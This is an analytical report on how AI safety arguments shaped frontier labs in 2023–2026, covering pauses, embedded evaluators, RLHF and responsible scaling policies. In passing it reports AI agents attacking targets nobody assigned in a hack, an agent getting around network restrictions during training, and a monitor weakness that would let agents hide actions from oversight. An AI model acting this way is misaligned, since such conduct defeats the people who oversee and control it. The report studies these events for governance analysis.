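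OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day or so. Without the staff there would have been no letter to endorse, so they clearly caused this step. But endorsing the letter required very little of the companies. When Anthropic gave its support, it pointed out that it had already argued in June that the world needed tools for pacing AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz defends the vagueness because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures overall and fewer from senior people.

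Employees also doubted that one company could act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a widespread belief that any lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. Given that belief, a letter to Washington made sense, and it let signatories ask for restraint without demanding a sacrifice from their own employer.

### Why OpenAI paused

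The incidents explain OpenAI's training pauses better than the letter does. In July, OpenAI said publicly that it had deactivated the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face hack and restricted researchers' access to it. According to Mowshowitz, Altman had described at least a partial halt in a podcast by 29 July, the day after the letter appeared. The September pause followed the discovery that an agent had got around network restrictions during training. In both cases, OpenAI had just lost control of its own software and needed to find out why.

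The safety staff may still have mattered, because someone had to recognise that the agents' behaviour was a sign of misaligned goals and not an ordinary security fault. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed had helped to investigate the hack. Without such people, executives might have fixed the network and resumed training the next day. But no published record shows that the safety staff had to overcome resistance from executives who wanted to continue training.

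### Why Amodei changed his position

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for wanting slower progress. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face hack had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

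Amodei was already concerned about speed in June, before the hack, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to a creature from *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. The hack therefore probably strengthened an existing belief. His later essay covers both reasons but does not mention Coxon, who had resigned only days earlier with a warning about the same dangers. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed only about the remedy.

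The timing of the resignation is consistent with it having influenced Amodei, but so is the timing of nearly everything else that happened that summer. The resignation may have affected when he published and how strongly he wrote. A draft from August would be strong evidence that Coxon's departure was not the cause, while an email in which Amodei said he could no longer stay silent after the resignation would be strong evidence that it was. The hack and the resignation also overlap as explanations, because the hack contributed to Coxon's decision to leave.

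Political pressure from outside the company also gave Amodei a reason to act. Nine days before the essay, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. A company in that position might offer voluntary measures, hoping to avoid harsher mandatory ones.

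Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a commercial motive. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and a company in the lead can benefit when everyone slows down. But that motive doesn't fit well with Amodei's later proposals, which would not obviously please investors. In November he asked for a law letting regulators block the training of unsafe models, and he opposed immunity from lawsuits for companies that complied with it.

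### The promise of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. The July letter did not ask for embedded evaluators, and their first trial began a week before the letter appeared. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

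OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the hack only the day before the pilot began. One day is very little time to arrange such access, so planning probably started before the discovery. Neither the letter nor Amodei's essay can have caused this first step.

Competition is the simplest explanation for Altman's promise in September. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that he responded to Amodei the same day, calling employee-like access "a great idea" and adding "we will do the same". He also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks, and the pilot had given it some experience with outside reviewers. OpenAI may already have been moving towards such a promise, but Amodei seems to have determined the date and much of the wording.

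Anthropic was the first to carry out its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites Amodei's commitment and the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the terms. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk evaluators use. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can remove information in a few predefined categories from METR's reports but cannot block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

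These are real concessions, because a company that wanted only good publicity would have kept a veto. The small number of evaluators is a bigger weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares itself with banks, which have large teams of resident examiners.

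OpenAI has done less. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the company's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and a fourth assessor, but argues that they do not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord may therefore have helped bring the evaluators in while giving OpenAI a lower standard to meet than the pledge.

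Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the evaluators' findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo has an interest in being hired, but its warning also applies to its own work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the hack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denies an implied accusation that he leaked the company's intellectual property.

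OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints its full statement, which mentions a further breach of trust without describing it, so outsiders cannot check the claim. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot disclose, but the effect on colleagues could be similar either way, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR got Korbak fired has reason to avoid all of them.

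Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, so it has not pulled back completely. The three had urged OpenAI in a letter to keep working with outside researchers, but the company said it was already finalising its contracts, so the letter may not have made any difference.

### Anthropic's delay

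Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model is the most expensive known step of the year that a lab has not attributed to an incident or a government order. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January so that it had time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable.

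According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei says neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred caused the delay. If so, the summer's hacks mattered only because they changed what he and his colleagues thought about the future. That would be ideological influence, and safety staff were in a good position to contribute to it. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's employees had signed the July letter, and some had asked for slower training.

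But Amodei controls most of the evidence. The model might have been late anyway, or short of computing power, and announcing the delay helped him promote his legislative proposals. He has also rejected the pause that Coxon wanted. Anthropic says it will postpone training again if its safeguards are not good enough by January. The case for safety staff's influence would be much stronger if private records showed that the model was otherwise ready and that safety staff had argued for the delay against colleagues who wanted to start.

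## Which proposals from outside safety groups became lab policy?

Most frontier labs have adopted two ideas from the safety community as standing practice. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. The other is the frontier safety policy, a lab's published rule that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Both are easier to trace than the delays of 2026 because their originators published them and some of the labs' documents name the people involved.

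### Training a model on people's choices

In RLHF, a model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the researchers assume that the chance of a person preferring A is:

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

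Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The researchers then adjust the first model by trial and error until its answers score highly. They usually also penalise it for straying far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it can produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Christiano, Leike and their colleagues made this practical for large neural networks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They worked with Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that showed the better behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. Backflips are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. The researchers estimated that 5,000 choices would cost about $36 at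 the American minimum wage.

The method had other sources. The 2017 paper cites TAMER, an earlier system in which a person rewarded a program as it acted, and several papers on learning from preferences. The formula comes from a 1952 statistical method for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Chatbots also needed the transformer, large amounts of text and a better reinforcement learning algorithm, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017.

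Several of the same people took the method from robots to chatbots. Christiano came to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the introduction to his interview with Filan (2021) about existential risk. In 2020 Christiano, Amodei and seven colleagues used human feedback to train a model that summarised text. Long Ouyang, one of the seven, led OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions, with Christiano and Leike among his co-authors. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022.

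The link between the 2017 paper and the product is therefore unusually clear. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the paper, so RLHF is a case of safety researchers influencing their own employers rather than an outside group persuading a lab.

### Did the research mainly help the product?

Some people in the safety community think RLHF did more for chatbot sales than for safety. Christiano defended his work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits, because a model that imitates good examples works nearly as well. A commenter found this baffling and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra research spending, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

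Another contributor to the discussion argued that OpenAI would have used RLHF anyway, because Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done "this or something else equally good". But Schulman's choices are weak evidence of what would have happened without safety researchers, because he wrote a paper on AI safety with Amodei, Christiano and three others in 2016. Google is a better comparison, since in early 2022 it described LaMDA, a chatbot that conversed fluently without RLHF. Commercial chatbots would probably have arrived without Christiano's work, perhaps somewhat later or in a less polished form, but nobody has a good estimate of how much later.

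The labs adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of the research programme that they could use at once. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Legg and colleagues, also proposed training AI assistants to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. A company selling a chatbot needs answers that customers like, but it has less immediate need for a way to supervise systems cleverer than their supervisors. OpenAI gave Leike's team on that problem much less computing power than it had promised. Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

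### ARC Evals and Anthropic

The frontier safety policy more plausibly came from outside the labs. In September 2023 ARC Evals, the project at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, proposed that labs adopt "responsible scaling policies". According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy should name the capabilities that a lab cannot yet handle safely, the protections they would require and the tests that would detect them early. The lab should also be prepared to pause if its protections fall behind those capabilities, and let outsiders check that it is keeping its commitments.

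One of ARC Evals' examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The lab would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft. If it couldn't stop misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would stop developing more models with the same abilities. For a model that could cause human extinction, a policy might require an indefinite pause.

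The safety community was divided over the scaling policies that labs adopted. ARC Evals hoped the policies would satisfy both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since scaling would stop only if tests found danger. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while good scaling policies were a necessary first step. A forum page on the subject from October 2023 lists a post that calls the policies "risk management done wrong". ARC Evals revised its own page that month, after readers worried that people would think it was offering the policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause.

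Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its first Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic published the policy a week before ARC Evals' page appeared. In the policy, Anthropic also thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". It borrowed ARC Evals' concept of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. A model that could do this would trigger stricter safeguards.

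The two organisations also had personal ties. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the proposal's content and design, and he was one of Anthropic's first trustees. Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the wording, was married to Anthropic's president. Thanking a respected nonprofit is easy, but the thanks, the borrowed concept and the consultations together are strong evidence that ARC Evals shaped the policy. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have had no policy, since its founders already wanted to be known for safety.

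Anthropic also adopted the pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

### The spread to other labs and into law

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for signs of autonomous replication before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, persuasion and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. DeepMind described it as informed by the wider conversation about "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term for the idea.

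Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. The claim also serves Anthropic's interests, as does Amodei's story about new recruits. A strong rival explanation is that the two labs were responding to the British government, which had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies for its AI summit in November 2023. ARC Evals could still have influenced them indirectly, because the government may have taken the idea from the group.

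Governments spread a version of ARC Evals' proposal beyond the labs that believed in it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included xAI and Meta, whose chief executive had dismissed talk of AI doomsday. Both companies published documents in February 2025, and Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

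Legislators then made parts of it compulsory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the two state laws and the European Union's AI Act.

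Legislators copied only some of the proposals. California requires a company to follow its own framework but does not require that framework to include a pause. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, goes further because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though they propose the criteria themselves.

### What Anthropic changed

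Anthropic loosened details of its policy several times before it dropped the pledge to pause. In October 2024 it stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, having decided that the level of ability it first considered did not need them. It also extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Anthropic (2026) records the lapses the company admitted at the time, including one round of tests that finished three days late. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic kept its central promise through these changes, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

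Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide list alone. The new policy promises delays in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which at first meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

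- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Yet Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the change, arguing that if one lab stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic admitted that the situation had not yet arisen. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

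Besides competition, another reason was that Anthropic had found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. ARC Evals had warned in 2023 that the science of these tests was very new. Anthropic also cited a RAND report that found that the strongest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat their purpose.

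In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. ARC Evals' proposal had also contained a narrower exception for competition. A developer could continue scaling if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous, but only after it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It also had to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

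Anthropic kept some of these conditions. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks others already create, it must explain what it did to encourage regulation, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. But ARC Evals had proposed that labs pause by default and continue only in exceptional cases, whereas under version 3 Anthropic expects to continue unless one of the two situations arises.

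Later revisions tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trustees request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, and made explicit that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. In July it stopped guaranteeing unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It also specified that a model would not count as highly capable if AI progress stayed steady overall, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Both promises of delay depend on this definition.

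### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI simplified its framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules. It listed autonomous replication as a subject for further research, so the concept at the centre of ARC Evals' proposal no longer triggered safeguards by itself at either company. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, and said it would announce any such change. Google DeepMind, by contrast, extended its framework to cover persuasion that September by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

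The "Critical" threshold began to affect OpenAI's work in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached it for cyberattacks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's changes since then have mostly been stricter, although a company could also revise thresholds just to keep its models from crossing them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI admits that the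 new requirements slow its releases and says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

### Does cost decide what survives?

The table compares ARC Evals' five components with what Anthropic, the earliest and closest adopter, first accepted and what remained in late 2026.

| Component | Proposed by ARC Evals | Anthropic in 2023 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
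|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Name the capabilities that would make scaling unsafe | Numbered safety levels, with autonomous replication as a trigger | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research |
| Protections | State what would contain each danger | Detailed requirements for the next level | Existing safeguards kept; arguments for safety replace fixed lists at higher levels |
| Evaluation | Test for early warning signs | Every three months | Risk reports every three to six months |
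| Response | Pause if protections fall behind | Pledge to pause | Promised delays in two situations |
| Accountability | Let outsiders check | Some procedural commitments | Outside review in some cases, with reviewers whom the trustees approve |

One plausible hypothesis is that labs keep safety proposals that place little burden on the business or improve the product, and drop the rest. RLHF fits this well, since customers preferred the models it produced. So does Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company withdrew before it ever had to act on it in a race. A long pause might have lost the company its place among the leading labs. By contrast, Anthropic says it met its ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs".

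Those costs were not trivial, however. The standard led Anthropic to build classifiers, separate models that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. In early 2025 its researchers reported that one version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 per cent. The classifiers do not benefit most customers and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic has nevertheless kept them since May 2025, and it promises in version 3 to maintain or improve them.

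Labs have also accepted much larger costs. Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026, although its policy did not require it to. It announced the postponement 11 days after its shares began trading, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the resulting delays costly. OpenAI's stricter reviews are also expensive, but they followed the Hugging Face hack. Both decisions are recent, so neither yet shows that a costly practice can last for years.

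Labs have also dropped proposals that required little effort, which contradicts the hypothesis. Sometimes the people who apply a proposal decide that it was badly designed. Anthropic once promised to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. Writing the tests in advance would have taken some staff time but delayed no product. The company abandoned the promise in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat levels.

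A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, but a rule that binds every lab reduces that risk. This may be why Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February and by November was asking for a law that could restrain every lab. Its October roadmap already included plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

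Existing law only partly protects the proposals. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but it lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic also meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can rewrite its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what it must do by law.

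## Do the arguments steer the labs, or do the labs use the arguments?

Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and dropped the pledge in 2026. Some critics think the company was freeing itself from a doomsday movement, and others think the pledge was publicity that had served its purpose. Anthropic's defenders think the pledge was sincere but competition made it too hard to keep. Most explanations of the labs' behaviour fit one of four readings, each of which makes different predictions.

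| Reading | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological capture | A small movement's beliefs decide what the labs build and which dangers they study | The movement's priorities win even when they cost the business money |
| Strategic use | Lab leaders talk about extinction because it sells products or brings helpful regulation | Warnings grow when they pay and fade when they hurt |
| Failure of the advocates | The labs took the fear and rejected the conclusion that nobody should build the technology | No lab stops, whatever its leaders say |
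| Partial influence under competition | Leaders believe the argument but act on it only where rivals or revenue allow | Caution grows with a secure lead, a rule that binds everyone or a low price |

More than one reading can be true of the same company, since a chief executive can believe a warning and also profit from it.

### Ideological capture

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make the fullest case for capture. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) groups seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. The four oldest movements look forward, in different ways, to technology that frees people from their biological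 limits.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and Gebru and Torres find the same wish to perfect the species in later writing about AI. They argue that rich believers fund the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they expect either paradise or extinction from it, and both expectations make AGI look like the most important project in the world. Meanwhile, they say, the labs exploit poorly paid workers who label data, and power concentrates in a few companies. They also object on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, so companies should build tools with defined purposes.

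The evidence for shared origins is good. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on an extropian mailing list in the 1990s. But in 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, likened the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory. The seven movements disagree about a great deal. Yudkowsky, for instance, wants governments to forbid what many transhumanists hope for. Huxley's politics also don't affect whether a language model can help someone make a biological weapon.

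In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. They studied web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions, and concluded that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a forum, take careers advice from a charity that shares the forum's outlook, enter an essay prize and then join a lab, where she does research that the forum's members discuss. Ahmed and her colleagues call the result an "epistemic community", Peter Haas's term for expert networks that advise governments, and argue that its ideas keep circulating because its members work across companies, universities and policy groups.

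Their study explains how a lab could fill up with people who share assumptions. But it describes a culture and doesn't trace particular decisions, so it can't show that any lab decision would have been different without that culture. Recruitment and teaching also reinforce each other at universities and churches, and the ideas that spread this way may be true or false.

Reporting on the movement's funders has mostly focused on Washington. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute. Horizon's director denied that the programme pursued particular policy goals. A funder that pays for a legislator's adviser may be able to influence the labs through legislation, though the adviser may disagree with the funder, and the legislator may ignore the advice.

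Some of the labs' behaviour fits capture well. Their safety policies concentrate on the catastrophes that most worry the safety community, and OpenAI moved persuasion, a danger closer to Gebru's concerns, out of its framework in 2025. But when the community's wishes have conflicted with the labs' commercial interests, the community has often lost. OpenAI refused its Superalignment team the chips it had promised, which a captured company would not have done. Meta and DeepSeek also pursue very general AI under leaders with no known ties to these movements. Gebru and Torres could answer that the ideology has spread far beyond its members, which may be true, but a theory that counts both believers and non-believers as evidence of capture is hard to test.

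### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his industry was building. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought harmed startups.

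Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and Sacks's charge relies on this. If a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.05 per cent of it, while a startup with $10 million loses half. A large lab could therefore benefit from the law even though it has to comply too.

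Dario Amodei answered a week later. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He also said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups, but it does less to show that Anthropic made a sacrifice, because the company already published the kind of safety framework the law requires.

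Another version of the charge concerns customers and investors. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", advertising its products by presenting them as dangerously good. A warning that a model can break into banks is also a claim that the model is very capable. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares, and days later it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

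OpenAI's lobbying gives the critics stronger evidence. In May 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate to license the most powerful models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harms. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's behavior is consistent with wanting credit for concern about AI risk without accepting much constraint, but also with honestly thinking each law was badly drafted.

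The labs don't all want the same rules, which complicates the charge that large labs use fear of AI to get laws that suit them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state laws. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards. If fear of AI reliably produced laws that suited large labs, Brockman would have little reason to fund a campaign against strict ones.

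### What would an insincere company do?

Public warnings are poor evidence of sincerity because a company could issue them without believing them. Anthropic's job interviews are poor evidence for the same reason. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Asking this doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, and most applicants can guess which answer the company would like. Still, Amodei has reportedly worried that so much money will make it harder to keep staff who care about the mission, and the question may be a sincere attempt to find such people.

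Giving up a product is better evidence that the arguments steer a company if the company would otherwise have sold it. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it had chosen not to develop "commercially attractive" image and video generators so that it could direct computing power to its research and safety priorities. But a company that simply preferred to sell software to businesses might make the same choice.

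A sincere company should also repeat its warnings to people who could punish it for them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). This is weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers put warnings into such documents to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. That counts against the view that Anthropic always says what it believes. It also counts against the marketing theory, since a company that used doom to impress investors would hardly have played it down in its main pitch to them.

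Private records and choices that put a company's business at risk are more informative. Altman called for safety in private emails to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, and Shane Legg warned of disaster in his doctoral thesis before DeepMind existed. Marketing cannot explain the origin of those beliefs, though it may explain how the companies use them now. Anthropic kept campaigning for regulation after Sacks's attack, while in conflict with an administration that could hurt its business. A company that talked about danger only for advantage would probably have said less.

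Some of Anthropic's policy aims also serve its business. Explaining its gift to Public First Action, Anthropic says it supports tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Both policies would slow Chinese competitors. They may be good policies, but Anthropic's support for them doesn't show whether it is concerned for humanity or for its market share. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be evidence of concern for humanity. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block the training of unsafe models comes close, because such a rule would often affect the lab with the most advanced model first. However, a leading lab might also welcome a rule that made it harder for others to catch up.

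### The fear without the conclusion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think even a sincere lab would cause a disaster by building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that because developers train modern AI systems rather than design them part by part, nobody can choose a system's goals or reliably find out what they are. If that is true of every method in use, a careful company that builds superintelligence would kill everyone just as a careless one would. They also reject having AI systems work out how to align their successors, because people would have to trust those systems before knowing how to make them trustworthy.

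Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the work everywhere. They suggest putting clusters of advanced chips under international monitoring, with a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads and where Yudkowsky works, announced in early 2024 that technical alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and turned to persuading politicians and the public. The institute had introduced several lab founders to the problem, but had concluded that its ideas were not making the labs safe.

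Their central prediction has held up, since no frontier lab has stopped for good. But the labs have done more than borrow Yudkowsky's vocabulary. Anthropic has postponed its next model by at least six weeks, at some expense, and OpenAI has held back a model.

The value of those steps depends on how large the danger is and whether developers can reduce it. If superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, a six-week delay gives people six more weeks to live and to agree on a ban. If the risk is 15 per cent and better safeguards could halve it, the same delay might prevent a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano think the danger is serious but that developers can reduce it, so they consider partial measures worthwhile. The labs rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion, which many others in the safety community never shared.

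### Belief under competition

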